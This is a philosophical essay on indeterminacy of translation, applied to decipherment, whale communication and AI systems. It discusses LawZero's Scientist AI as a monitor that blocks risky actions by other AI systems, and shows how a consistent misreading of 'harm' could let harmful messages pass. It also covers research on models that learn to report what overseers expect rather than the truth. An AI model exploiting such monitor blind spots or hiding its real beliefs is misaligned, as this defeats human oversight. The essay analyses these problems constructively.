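Ancient scripts often survive in too few texts for this method, so decipherment programs rely on a known related language instead. In 2010 Benjamin Snyder, Regina Barzilay and Kevin Knight tested a program on Ugaritic, a language of ancient Syria, using Hebrew as the known language. The program matched 29 of the 30 Ugaritic letters to the right Hebrew ones and found the related Hebrew word for 60% of the Ugaritic words that have one. In 2019 Jiaming Luo, Yuan Cao and Barzilay improved on the Ugaritic result and also tried Linear B, the script of Mycenaean Greece. Their program found the related Greek word for 67.3% of the Linear B words that have one.

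These programs assume that related words have similar sounds in a similar order, and that a sign in one script usually corresponds to the same sign or signs in the other. They don't assume that the writers had similar beliefs, but someone has to choose the related language. The researchers knew which language to supply because scholars had deciphered both test scripts decades earlier. Michael Ventris, who deciphered Linear B in 1952, had expected for years that its language was related to Etruscan. A later program by Luo, Barzilay and others also estimates how closely a lost language is related to each candidate. It found no strong evidence that Iberian, an ancient language of Spain that nobody fully understands, is related to Basque.

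Ventris's decipherment passed a test that did not depend on any earlier translation. A tablet he had not used to work out the signs lists vessels next to small drawings of them. When the signs are read with the sound values he assigned, a word like the Greek for "tripod" appears beside a three-legged cauldron, and words for "four-handled" and "three-handled" appear beside jars with that many handles. The drawings gave some evidence of what the words referred to, as shared surroundings do more fully for an interpreter in the field.

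### Ruling out translators that produce nonsense

Whale calls have no known relative among human languages, and if whales talk, they presumably talk about different things than humans do. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked whether translation might be possible anyway. They assume only that correct translations will be plausible English, not that whales and humans say similar things in similar proportions.

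A *prior* represents plausibility by giving each English text a probability of being what a whale's message means. The method takes a fixed set of candidate translators, applies each one to the recorded messages, and chooses the one whose translations have the highest combined probability. Suppose a whale reports coming back from the reef, where there were many sea turtles. A translator that always translated the whale's word for "reef" as "ocean basin" would be consistent, but this translation would be implausible because sea turtles do not gather in the deep ocean. The language model GPT-3 gave the mistaken version a probability about a thousand times lower than the original. Over enough messages, the method should reject such a translator.

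In one version of the theory, a fraction α of all texts, scattered at random, are nonsense that neither whales nor English speakers would produce. Whenever a wrong translator makes a mistake, it has roughly a chance α of producing nonsense, and a single piece of nonsense eliminates it. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the chosen translator gets no more than this fraction of texts wrong:

(6 ÷ α) × max(1/m, 16/T) × ln(6N/δ)

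Here m is the number of recorded messages, T is roughly the number of different messages in the language, and N is the number of candidate translators. If there are 100,000 possible messages and 100,000 candidates, half of all texts are nonsense, and δ is 0.01, the bound is about 21% with 1,000 recordings and about 3.4% with 10,000. Further recordings do not lower it because T sets a floor. A language with more possible messages would have a lower floor, so in one sense richer languages can be easier to translate. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no method can always do much better.

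They tested this on artificial data with 100,000 numbered sentences and 100,000 random translators, one of which was correct. The average error of the surviving translators fell as the program saw more sentences and as α rose. If α is 0.5, each sentence eliminates about half of the wrong translators, so after 17 sentences fewer than one wrong translator is left on average. If α is 0, no amount of text eliminates any. The bound requires many more sentences because it also has to cover translators that are wrong about only a few things.

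A second version gives languages some structure. Three Welsh sentences illustrate it: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". Suppose a reader knows no Welsh but has English sentences stating that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring and herring eat tiny shrimps. "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so it probably means "shark". "Eog" is then salmon, which sharks eat, and "bennog" is herring, which salmon eat.

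Goldwasser and colleagues tested this version with ten English words and invented languages of up to ten words. Larger vocabularies led to fewer mistakes, because a word with more connections to other words is harder to confuse with them. But if two words have exactly the same connections, no amount of text is enough to tell them apart.

These results concern how much text is enough, not how long a computer would take to search through the translators. They also assume that a correct translator is among the candidates and, in the version with nonsense, that the prior never rules out anything whales say. The assumption about the prior could fail if whales believe things no English writer would think of.

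The choice of prior reintroduces something like the principle of humanity, because a prior made by prompting a language model with a whale as the speaker reflects what people think they would say if they were whales. GPT-3 rated "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times as likely as "I just ate a giant squid", but after the words "A sperm whale said:", it rated the squid more than 5,000 times as likely as the cheeseburger.

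### Sperm whales and invented languages

The theory came out of Project CETI, which studies sperm whales off the Caribbean island of Dominica. In 2022 the project began installing underwater microphones across a 20-by-20-kilometre area. The microphones collect more than three terabytes of recordings a month.

Sperm whales communicate in *codas*, short patterns of clicks. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed nearly 9,000 codas and described 18 rhythms and five tempos, which the whales combine with extra clicks and gradual changes of speed. In 2025 Gašper Beguš and colleagues reported that the clicks also differ in sound, in ways that resemble the differences between vowels. Goldwasser and colleagues' theory implies that a richer system should be easier to translate, so these findings are encouraging if the variations carry meaning. But both studies describe the form of the calls,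 and neither shows what any coda is about.

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried the back-and-forth method on languages that AI programs had developed. One program received a photograph and sent a six-symbol message, which another program used to pick the photograph out of ten. After training together, they succeeded 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers then trained a translator on the messages and a collection of English photo captions, with no information about which caption went with which message.

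The translator's BLEU scores ranged from 6.08 to 9.21, depending on how similar the ten photographs were. Translations of messages from untrained programs scored 0.071, and a translator that learned from Chinese captions in the same way scored 5.65. So the invented messages carried some information about the photographs that the translator could turn into English. But a translation also gets a higher BLEU score if it sounds like a caption. On a separate measure of how well a text fits a picture, the best translations scored 0.19, compared with 0.15 for the untrained programs and 0.29 for human captions. One translation mentioned a mouse that was not in the photograph.

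Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about what the messages meant. The researchers scored each translation against what people had written about the photograph, but they suspect that some programs distinguished photographs by camera angle, background or object size. A message that meant "something tall and patchy in front of green" could be translated as "a giraffe in a field" and earn full marks. The invented languages also had something in common with ours from the start, because the programs used an image network trained on photographs that people had sorted.

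### What the scores can show about indeterminacy

Nearly every score in these trials measures how closely a program's output matches something people had already accepted, such as a human translation, a scholar's reading or a caption. A high score shows that a program can recover the accepted translation from how people use words, if it is built on the assumption that both languages are used in similar ways. That is good evidence that rival translations need not stop an interpreter in practice, at least between similar languages.

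A translation program's success is not evidence against Quine's claim that no fact makes the accepted translation the only correct one. Quine expected human translators to settle on "rabbit" for "gavagai" because they assume that other people are like them, and a program built on a similar assumption should settle there too. The program's scores also can't rule out reassigned reference, since a reading on which "London" refers to Sydney, with every other word adjusted to match, would lead to the same translated sentences.

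Whale calls have no accepted translation to compare a new one with. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that millions of fluent and consistent translations would be a good sign, but they admit that two creatures might talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. Tests like the one Ventris's tablet provided would help. For example, if a translator translates a coda as a warning about orcas, researchers can check whether orcas are nearby and whether the other whales react.

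Goldwasser and colleagues define a translator's errors by comparing its translations with those of an imaginary mermaid fluent in both English and whale. This assumes there is a correct translation, but Quine would have asked whether two equally fluent mermaids must give the same one.

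## AI systems that infer what is true from what people say

A system that people consult about the world has to work out what people's writing means and which of it is true, whereas the programs that learned to translate without a dictionary never had to decide whether their texts were true. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called the *Scientist AI*. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal, is now building it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it will first be used to monitor other AI systems, estimate the probability that an action would cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

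An ordinary language model learns to continue text much as people would. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model trained on this text would tend to repeat the claim. They want a system that would learn more about the people who say it without becoming more likely to agree with them.

### From records to probabilities

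*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this would work. Software first converts every piece of text into a statement that is definitely true or false, and marks it as one of two kinds. A *factual observation* records a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proved statement. A *communication act* records that someone said something, with the source and date, and leaves open whether what they said is true. For example, it is true that Ptolemy wrote "The Sun revolves around the Earth", although the claim itself is false. Most text becomes communication acts, including text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", which becomes a record that a certain person said it.

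To explain these records, one part of the system, the Explainer, proposes *latent variables*, unobserved quantities that would help explain the records. Another part, the Predictor, estimates how probable each one is. Whenever someone asserts a claim, the Explainer has to include the truth of that claim among the possible explanations. If a doctor wrote in 1750 that marsh air causes malaria, the Predictor has to estimate the probability that marsh air really causes it. The system can also consider other explanations, such as that the doctor's teachers had said so.

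A single fact can explain many remarks. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flood in any week, and each of three newspapers reports a flood with probability 0.9 if there was one and 0.01 if there was not. The probability that all three report a flood is 0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.01³, or about 0.073. Each newspaper reports a flood in 9.9% of weeks, so a model that used only this rate and treated the three as unrelated would give a probability of about 0.001. Adding the flood as a latent variable makes the reports about 75 times more probable, but adding a false story that all three newspapers copied from a news agency might do the same. The reports probably have a common cause, but the system needs other records, such as the height of the river, to tell whether that cause was a flood.

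Finally, LawZero would train the Predictor towards a particular set of probabilities:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement someone asks about, x is whatever they want the system to suppose, and Dₙ is the full set of n records. P₀ is the *prior*, which assigns a starting probability to every possible account of what causes what, with shorter accounts generally more probable. Nobody can calculate Pₙ exactly, so the Predictor approximates it. Its training never takes into account the effects of its answers, because Bengio and colleagues do not want it to learn to influence people.

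A user could then ask whether people of the doctor's time would have said, as he did, that marsh air causes malaria, and ask separately whether it does.

### Which principles of interpretation the design relies on

Bengio and colleagues make two assumptions about meaning that they say rest on informal arguments. The first, which they call factual latent dominance, is that the best explanations of the records will usually include facts about the world as well as facts about what people say. They reason that the state of the world generally causes people's beliefs, which in turn cause their remarks.

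This resembles Davidson's Principle of Correspondence, which says that speakers respond to the same features of the world as their interpreter. But the design does not require speakers to be mostly right, because a fact can explain a remark without making it true. For example, people wrongly blamed marsh air for illness because those who lived near marshes fell ill more often. The system can also learn from the records that some sources are more reliable than others. In this respect the design is closer to Lewis's version of charity, which expects people to believe what their evidence would have led us to believe.

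The second assumption is that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor will not confidently rule out the intended meaning of a question unless the data logically require it. Charity and coherence are rules for choosing between interpretations, while this assumption states the result such rules are supposed to achieve. Bengio and colleagues note that existing language models handle language well, but grant that this does not guarantee that a latent variable stands for what its wording suggests.

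They therefore add an argument about what they call semantic anchoring. Many authors use the same words, on many subjects, in paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. A variable with a hidden odd meaning might fit some of these records, but it would generally fail to fit them all, and the system would need a longer description to make up for this. Each part of the argument corresponds to an idea about interpretation, and the rain example shows how much each can establish.

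| What the design relies on | Closest idea about interpretation | Effect on reading "glip" as "it is dry" |
|---|---|---|
| Facts help to cause what people say | Correspondence | None by itself, since the weather causes the man's remarks on both readings |
| Paraphrases, translations and contradictions must fit together | Coherence | None, since the reversed beliefs are just as consistent |
| An odd hidden meaning takes longer to describe | Naturalness | Little, since dry weather is about as natural a meaning as rain |
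| Measurements use the same words as people's remarks | Triangulation | Counts strongly against it, if whoever recorded the measurement used the word correctly |

Measurements are the only item in the table that could settle this case. They work like triangulation because a rain gauge and a speaker respond to the same rain. But the Predictor learns from a fixed set of records, so it cannot lead a man into the fog to see whether he takes back what he said. Researchers would have to run that test and add the result to the records for a later version.

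### What one verified record adds

After a long record of the man's remarks and the weather, the odds that "glip" meant rain rather than dry weather were 19 to 1. Suppose that a clerk who chooses the wrong word 1% of the time now reads a rain gauge on a wet day and enters "glip" as a verified fact. The probability of this entry was 0.99 if "glip" means that it is raining and 0.01 if it means that it is dry. The entry therefore multiplies the odds by 99, to 1,881 to 1.

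One entry has such a large effect only because the calculation assumes the clerk uses "glip" correctly 99% of the time. The interpreter was never that sure of the man. The table shows how the result changes if she is less sure of the clerk.

| What she assumes about the clerk | Odds for "rain" after one entry | Highest the odds can go with more entries |
|---|---|---|
| He is right 99% of the time | 1,881 to 1 | No limit |
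| There is a 0.95 chance that he is right 99% of the time, and a 0.05 chance that he is right only 1% of the time | About 303 to 1 | 361 to 1 |
| He and the man are either both mostly right or both mostly wrong | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

In the second row, the clerk is another speaker whom she trusts as much as she trusted the man. In the third row, anything that might have misled the man would also have misled the clerk, so she learns nothing new about the word from the entry.

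Marking a record as verified therefore helps only if the person or program marking it is right. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact. An astronomer in Ptolemy's time might have marked "The Sun orbits the Earth" as verified, since he could watch the Sun cross the sky every day.

### Whether the design assumes what Davidson said nobody could infer

Someone who accepts Davidson's argument could object that the design takes for granted what claims mean. It gives the system a variable for whether a claim is true, but does not tell it which state of the world would make the claim true. In the rain example, the Explainer would propose that what the man said is true, and both readings of "glip" would predict all his remarks equally well. Training towards Pₙ would then leave the odds between the two readings as the prior set them. Bengio and colleagues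 want this prior to be neutral. If a neutral prior treated speakers who are usually right and speakers who are usually wrong as equally likely, the odds would stay even however much the man said.

The software that prepares the records also has to interpret them before training begins. Bengio and colleagues want it to recognise that "Red is the best color" expresses a preference, although it looks like a claim about the world. It would also have to detect that someone who says "Lovely weather" in a storm is joking. They do not provide a method for doing this.

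Bengio and colleagues do not discuss Davidson or Quine, but they could give a good reply: their task is not radical interpretation, because the people building the system already speak the languages in which the records are written. The records can include dictionaries, translations and gauge readings that use the same words as everyone else. Davidson's argument concerns an interpreter who starts without knowing what speakers believe or what their words mean. The Scientist AI is more like a listener who already understands most of the words when Charles talks about Caesar. We make the assumption in the first row of the table about the clerk whenever we read a weather report.

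This reply seems right about the designers, but the network that becomes the Predictor does not have their knowledge at the start. Bengio and colleagues would begin with random settings, not an existing language model. The network receives a gauge reading as one more piece of text, and it can learn what "rain" means only because people who knew the word chose which readings to attach it to. Davidson's argument therefore shows that the system's answers would depend on interpretation people had already done, not that the design would fail. This makes it important to ask about claims for which people have recorded no measurements.

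### Claims that nobody has measured

If the system has learned what "rain" means from a thousand gauge readings, the word will presumably mean the same on a day when nobody reads the gauge. The system is also fairly unlikely to go wrong about the claim that marsh air causes malaria. No instrument can test that claim directly, but it implies things that people can measure, such as how often those who sleep under mosquito nets fall ill.

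Claims about what someone intended are harder to verify. Bengio and colleagues count people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, and say that we can generally only estimate their probability. They do not promise that the system would arrive at moral truths.

In the rain example, suppose half of all days are rainy. A system with both the weather records and the man's remarks could predict the weather without knowing what "glip" means, because the chance of rain on a day when he says it is 0.9 on either reading. But the chance that his remark is *true* is 0.9 on the ordinary reading and 0.1 on the reversed one. If nobody has ever measured what a speaker is talking about, the system has no such records and has to estimate whether the remark is true.

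An AI system could estimate how reliable a source is on a subject where nobody can check its claims by using its record on other subjects. If a source was right about 95 of the 100 claims that someone checked, the simplest assumption is that it is about as reliable on everything else. This is often reasonable, but villagers who were nearly always right about which of their neighbours had malaria were wrong about what caused it. The system could allow reliability to differ between subjects, but then it would have no data about reliability on the subjects nobody can check.

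The system could more plausibly fail by learning what a well-informed person would say, instead of what is true, than by reversing a word. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Someone asks whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. The system's developers can reward only the answers that seem right to them. One system might learn to give its own best guess, and another to give the answer the developers would give. If the developers were always right during training, both would earn the same rewards, but the second would repeat the developers' mistakes whenever they were wrong later.

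Friedl and colleagues prove that perfect feedback during training does not rule out the second system if the training method does not favor any one of the systems that perform equally well. If the developers make mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that earns the highest possible reward will be of the second kind. They say their results also apply to systems such as the Scientist AI. They assume that the developers and the system share a language, so the reply to Davidson's argument does not remove this problem.

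The theorem shows only that such training may go wrong, and Bengio and colleagues could answer that their prior favours shorter explanations. "The sun was shining" seems simpler than "a careful person with these instruments would say that the sun was shining". But the system already has to learn what people would say in order to explain all those communication acts, so using that knowledge again might add very little to the length of the explanation. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved this problem. They expect the Explainer to help, because it has to state the considerations behind an answer in words that people can inspect.

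A consistent misreading could also weaken Bengio and colleagues' argument for safety, which relies on dangerous systems needing many coordinated mistakes. In one illustration, a chatbot seriously harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 risky messages, so the Predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 messages as safe. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They note that their theorem does not assume independence. But if the Predictor had learned that "harm" means harm an observer would notice, that one misreading could make it misjudge every message whose harm was hard to notice. They argue that a dangerous misreading would generally conflict with paraphrases and contradictions, but this one might be consistent with them.

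### Evidence from ordinary language models

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The model learned to separate the two groups because this helped it predict what came next. This supports the idea that a system can learn truth as a latent variable from text. But this separation does not show which group is true, so someone still has to say whether at least a few of the statements are true.

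Other results are less encouraging. A mistaken reading is supposed to count as worse because it takes longer to describe. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether language models favour correct answers for a similar reason. The training data contained each mathematics problem twice, once with the correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one that the method for making errors could have produced. A model that only copied how often it had seen each solution would score 50%.

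| Wrong solutions | Score with 86 million parameters | Score with about 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 59.0% | 56.6% |
| One consistent false rule | 48.8% | 49.3% |

The models preferred correct solutions to ones with random errors, but not to ones that followed a consistent false rule. In the latter comparison, the smaller model scored slightly below 50%, partly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Among solutions of equal length, it scored 49.3%. An exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, for which the score was 55.6%. Making this rule longer to describe, by having it store 64 numbers instead of one, did not make the models favour correct solutions more.

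Krestnikov also altered half of a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan", every "Paris" to "Tokyo" and so on. When the models then compared new paragraphs with their altered versions, they preferred the originals slightly less than half the time. This is rather like changing what every name refers to, and as long as the changes were consistent, the models had no basis for preferring the originals.

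These were ordinary models, with no measurements and no labels showing who had said what. Bengio and colleagues expect a false reading to conflict with evidence from many different subjects, but this data contained little that conflicted with a false rule for multiplication. When Krestnikov added chains of checks to the problems, the models favoured correct solutions over the false rule more often, though only on a cruder measure. The results still suggest that consistency and brevity will not expose a consistent error unless other evidence conflicts with it.

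The marks might also fail. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models came to treat a claim as true after further training on documents that described the claim and said it was false. This happened in every model tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, and models also learned claims labelled as fiction as if they were true. If the Scientist AI treated its marks in the same way, a record that someone had said the Earth was flat could teach it that the Earth is flat. It might do better because it would learn from marked records from the start and would have a separate variable for whether each claim is true. But it might not, since the models in these experiments learned the claim even though the documents plainly said it was false.

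### Proposed tests

Bengio and colleagues list several tests of their assumptions about meaning. The table adds an example of how a system might fail each test.

| Test | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| Inspect the explanations that the Explainer proposes | It explains people's remarks about malaria only by what other people had said |
| Ask whether a claim is true, and separately whether people would assert it | The two probabilities stay close together even when measurements contradict what people say |
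| Ask the same question in other words or another language | A claim gets a probability of 0.9 in English and 0.4 in French |
| Check contradictions and logical consequences | A claim gets 0.8 and its denial gets 0.5 |
| Ask about the truth of claims on subjects where the records contain mostly remarks | It gives confident answers that the evidence does not support |

Tests of translation and contradiction could expose a confused system, but a system with a consistent misreading would pass them. For example, if a system had learned to report what a careful scientist would say instead of what is true, its answers would agree in English and French, and its probabilities for a claim and its denial would add up to 1. It might also pass a test that compares its answers with what people would assert, because a careful scientist often disagrees with most people.

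Researchers could look for such a misreading by keeping some measurements out of the training data. They might include everything people wrote about sunshine but leave out the readings from sunshine recorders, then compare the system's answers with those readings. The comparison would be most useful for days when people were wrong about the sunshine. A good result would still leave some doubt about intentions, because there are no readings of intentions to hold back.

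Researchers could also train a system only on records from before anyone linked malaria to mosquitoes. Even an ideal reasoner might have thought marsh air was the most likely cause on that evidence, so a wrong answer would not in itself be a failure. It would be more informative to test whether the system was less certain than the doctors were, since the records would contain thousands of confident remarks and very few experiments.

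A limited search in December 2026 found no published results from a trained Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, but they suggest that researchers could learn something by further training an existing language model on marked records. Fornasiere and colleagues say LawZero is testing each part of the system at increasing scales. Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

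## When remaining indeterminacy changes an answer

Someone who relies on an interpretation does not need it to be the only one that fits the evidence. If a stranger tells a traveller that the train to Rome leaves at nine, she needs to know whether it does. She can ignore any dispute about his words that would not change the answer.

### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Davidson thought that the indeterminacy left at the end of an interpretation was harmless, and compared it to having two scales for temperature. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and either number is correct as long as we say which scale we are using. If the temperature rises from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the number doubles, but in Fahrenheit it only goes from 50 to 68. This difference arises only because the scales put zero in different places, so studying the weather more closely wouldn't show which scale is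 right. In a passage that *A Defense of Derangement* quotes, Davidson says that indeterminacy likewise shows that "certain apparent distinctions are not significant".

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that rival interpretations are different ways of describing the same stable pattern in a speaker's behaviour. He did not conclude that having more than one interpretation means there are no facts about meaning, just as having two scales does not make temperature unreal.

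The comparison works less well for another of Davidson's examples. Suppose a jeweller says "blue" of emeralds and other things that most people call green. We can take her word to mean green, in which case she is right about emeralds, or blue, in which case she is wrong about their colour. Davidson thought an interpreter could choose either reading as long as the interpreter kept to it, but, as with "glip", the choice affects whether what the jeweller says is true.

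Whether the remaining indeterminacy matters depends on what someone wants to know. If the jeweller says that the stone in a closed box is blue, an interpreter who knows her habits will expect a green stone, whether she uses "blue" to mean green or mistakes green stones for blue ones. A customer who wants a green stone can buy it without deciding what she means, but a judge who has to decide whether she described the stone falsely needs an answer to that question.

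### Quine and Chomsky

Quine thought rival translations could conflict more seriously, with the same sentence true on one and false on the other. Chomsky saw this as the ordinary underdetermination found in any science, whereas Quine held that translation stays open even when every physical fact is settled. By contrast, once we have accepted a theory of physics and know the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas, no question about its temperature remains.

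In Quine's example, the indeterminacy would make little difference to most decisions. His two linguists disagree only about the speaker's theoretical sentences, so they would give the same advice to anyone asking what to expect to see. In his later work, Quine came close to giving up the claim that theories like A and B contradict each other. He counted them as rivals if nobody could reduce one to the other, term by term and sentence by sentence. If both theories could be true, attributing B instead of A to the speaker need not make anything he says false.

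The dispute mainly affects whether someone with a decision to make should keep looking for evidence. If Chomsky is right, one translation may be correct, and a new kind of evidence, perhaps about the speaker's brain, might show which, whereas if Quine is right, she can only choose the most convenient translation. She will usually have to act before philosophers settle this, so she needs to know whether the translations she can't rule out would lead her to act differently.

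### A working test and four cases

A practical test is whether a rival interpretation changes the truth value of a sentence that someone will act on.

Reassigning what every word refers to never changes an answer, as with the goat and the hut. In Davidson's example, "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome. With matching changes to the other words, "The train to Rome leaves at nine" keeps its truth condition, so the traveller catches the same train. She would go wrong only if she mixed the two interpretations. If she took "Rome" from the odd one and the other words from the ordinary one, she would conclude that the stranger had told her about a train to open sea.

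The answer can change when a word fits two properties that have always gone together. Hartry Field's *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* gives the example of "heavier than", as people used it before Newton. It could have meant having more mass, which is the amount of matter in a thing, or having more weight, which is the pull of gravity on it. In any one place, the object with more mass also has more weight, so comparing objects side by side could not show which property the word stood for. But things weigh about 0.5% less at the equator than at the poles, so a gold bar shipped from the far north to the equator loses weight while keeping its mass. "The bar is lighter than it was" is then true if the word is about weight and false if it is about mass. An interpreter can ask speakers about a case like this, but if they have never considered one, they may have no settled answer.

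A word's vagueness changes the answer only in borderline cases. Field points out that "rich" plainly applies to billionaires, but that it is indeterminate whether it applies to certain moderately rich people. Vagueness is a separate problem from reassigned reference. Nimtz (2005) notes that Quine's and Davidson's arguments would apply even to a language without vagueness. Making "harm" precise would therefore not stop anyone from reassigning its reference, and the word would still be vague if everyone kept to its ordinary reference.

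Suppose an AI system blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of causing harm. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose is similar, but compares the chance of harm with what it would be if the system gave no answer. The table uses invented figures to show how the result depends on whether serious distress counts as harm.

| Action | Chance of injury | Chance of injury or serious distress | Result |
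|---|---|---|---|
| Sending someone a bread recipe | 0.01% | 0.02% | Allowed either way |
| Telling a patient about a bad test result | 0.1% | 20% | Blocked only if distress counts |
| Explaining how to disable a car's brakes | 5% | 6% | Blocked either way |

People disagree about whether distress at true information is a harm, and more accurate predictions would not settle what to do about the patient, so whoever sets up the system has to decide.

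A mistake that a whole community has built into a word is harder to notice. Suppose some villagers use "tolm" for a fever that brings shivering fits every other day, and also insist that nothing is tolm unless marsh air caused it. We could take "tolm" to mean malaria, or to mean a fever caused by marsh air, in which case nobody has ever had it. A family asks whether there is any tolm in a hill town far from the marshes, and the villagers say no. But mosquitoes breed in the town's water tanks, and many people there have malaria. The villagers' answer is false if "tolm" means malaria and true if it means a fever caused by marsh air, but the family will be in danger either way. Every villager would give the same answer, so the family would hear no disagreement that might make them doubt it.

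### Interpreting the AI system too

An AI system that learns about the world from text has to interpret what people wrote, and its users then have to interpret the system. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers sets out a research programme for describing AI systems by their *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. Researchers need to know more than which concepts are active in a system, because the concepts of killing and of humans would be active whether it represented "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". They also need to know the system's attitude, since believing that an earthquake has happened is very different from having an earthquake as a goal.

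Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, in which a second program lists a system's most important attitudes as they change. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers connects this to Lewis's problem of working out Karl's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about him. Nobody has all those facts about a person, but researchers can inspect nearly everything an AI system computes.

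One method uses a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict something from a system's internal activity. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, and their probe predicted from the network's activity which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activity representing a black piece on one square to represent a white piece, the network chose moves that suited a white piece there. The activity therefore carried information about the board, and the network used that information to choose its moves.

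Chalmers thinks that a good theory of what internal states represent will probably need both information and use, because theories based on use "often leave many indeterminacies". For example, a rival to the chess log could record that the program wants to lose and judges with probability 0.8 that the queen move will lose, which would explain the same move. If the state in question usually occurs before moves that do lead to a win, that favours the ordinary log. But we then assume that the program is mostly right about chess, as the interpreter assumed that the man was mostly right about rain.

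*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) argues that such constraints may still leave several incompatible lists of attitudes, so that there is no unique sequence of thoughts to log. The log's contents would then depend partly on choices the interpreter had already made. This seems right, but not every difference between logs matters. A log that reassigned the reference of every word would be as useful as the ordinary one, but readers would act quite differently if a log listed an earthquake among the agent's goals instead of its beliefs.

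Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give a more practical reason for doubt. Researchers train a probe for truth on statements they have labelled true or false. But the statements labelled true may be nearly the same as those "widely believed by experts", so the probe may have learned to detect expert belief instead. This is the same problem as with "heavier than", because truth and expert belief differ only on claims that the experts have got wrong.

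Friedman and Duede also doubt that probes can distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating something as true for practical purposes. For example, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she defends him, without believing it. We could find out whether she believes it by changing what is at stake, perhaps by asking whether she would trust him with her savings. Friedman and Duede recommend similar tests for AI systems that vary the prompts, tools and conversations, alongside research on the systems' internal activity.

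In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects to words such as "believe" and "know" because they suggest that AI systems have the same psychological states as living things. Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" to avoid this implication, but DeVita thinks that such explanations are psychological in name only. Someone who asks a system whether a bridge will hold doesn't need to settle this dispute, but she does need to know what the system's answer depends on.

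Mistakes in the two interpretations can add up. If there is a 90% chance that the system has understood what people mean by "safe" and an independent 90% chance that we have understood the system, the chance that both are right is 81%. A mistake can also go undetected because both interpretations share it. If everyone blames marsh air for malaria, the system will probably learn to treat that claim as true, and researchers will label it true when they train their probe. The probe will then seem to confirm that the system has learned a fact.

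### What a user can do

A user can begin by asking the same question in several ways. Chalmers suggests that if the answers change with the wording, the system has no stable belief on the subject, and compares this to what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. The user should not simply pick the answer that sounds most confident. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when a system that only produces text contradicts itself, it is not obvious what evidence could show which answer is its real belief. We can see whether a dog goes to look for unattended food, but such a system has no other behavior to observe. Systems that also use tools or carry out tasks provide more evidence.

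A system that consistently misreads a word may give the same answer however she phrases the question, so she should also ask about consequences. The family could have asked whether people in the hill town have shivering fits every other day. A parent who wants to know whether well water is "safe" can ask whether it could make a baby ill, because some wells contain enough nitrate to harm a young baby but not an adult. If a system gives a 98% chance that the water is safe and a 20% chance that it would make a baby ill, it probably interpreted "safe" as safe for adults, and the parent should act on the answer about babies.

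Sometimes nobody can ask a further question. Suppose an engineer wrote in an old report that a bridge is safe for "a loaded wagon", and a driver thinks it equally likely that he meant two tonnes or five. If her lorry weighs one tonne, the report covers it on either reading. If it weighs three tonnes, there is only a 50% chance that the report covers it, however reliable the engineer was. She should then treat her doubt about what he meant as doubt about whether the report gives her any reason to cross.

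This works because the engineer presumably had some weight in mind. But when people disagree about whether distress counts as harm, there may be no correct answer to assign a probability to. A system could then report the chance of injury and the chance of distress separately, so the person responsible can decide how much each matters.
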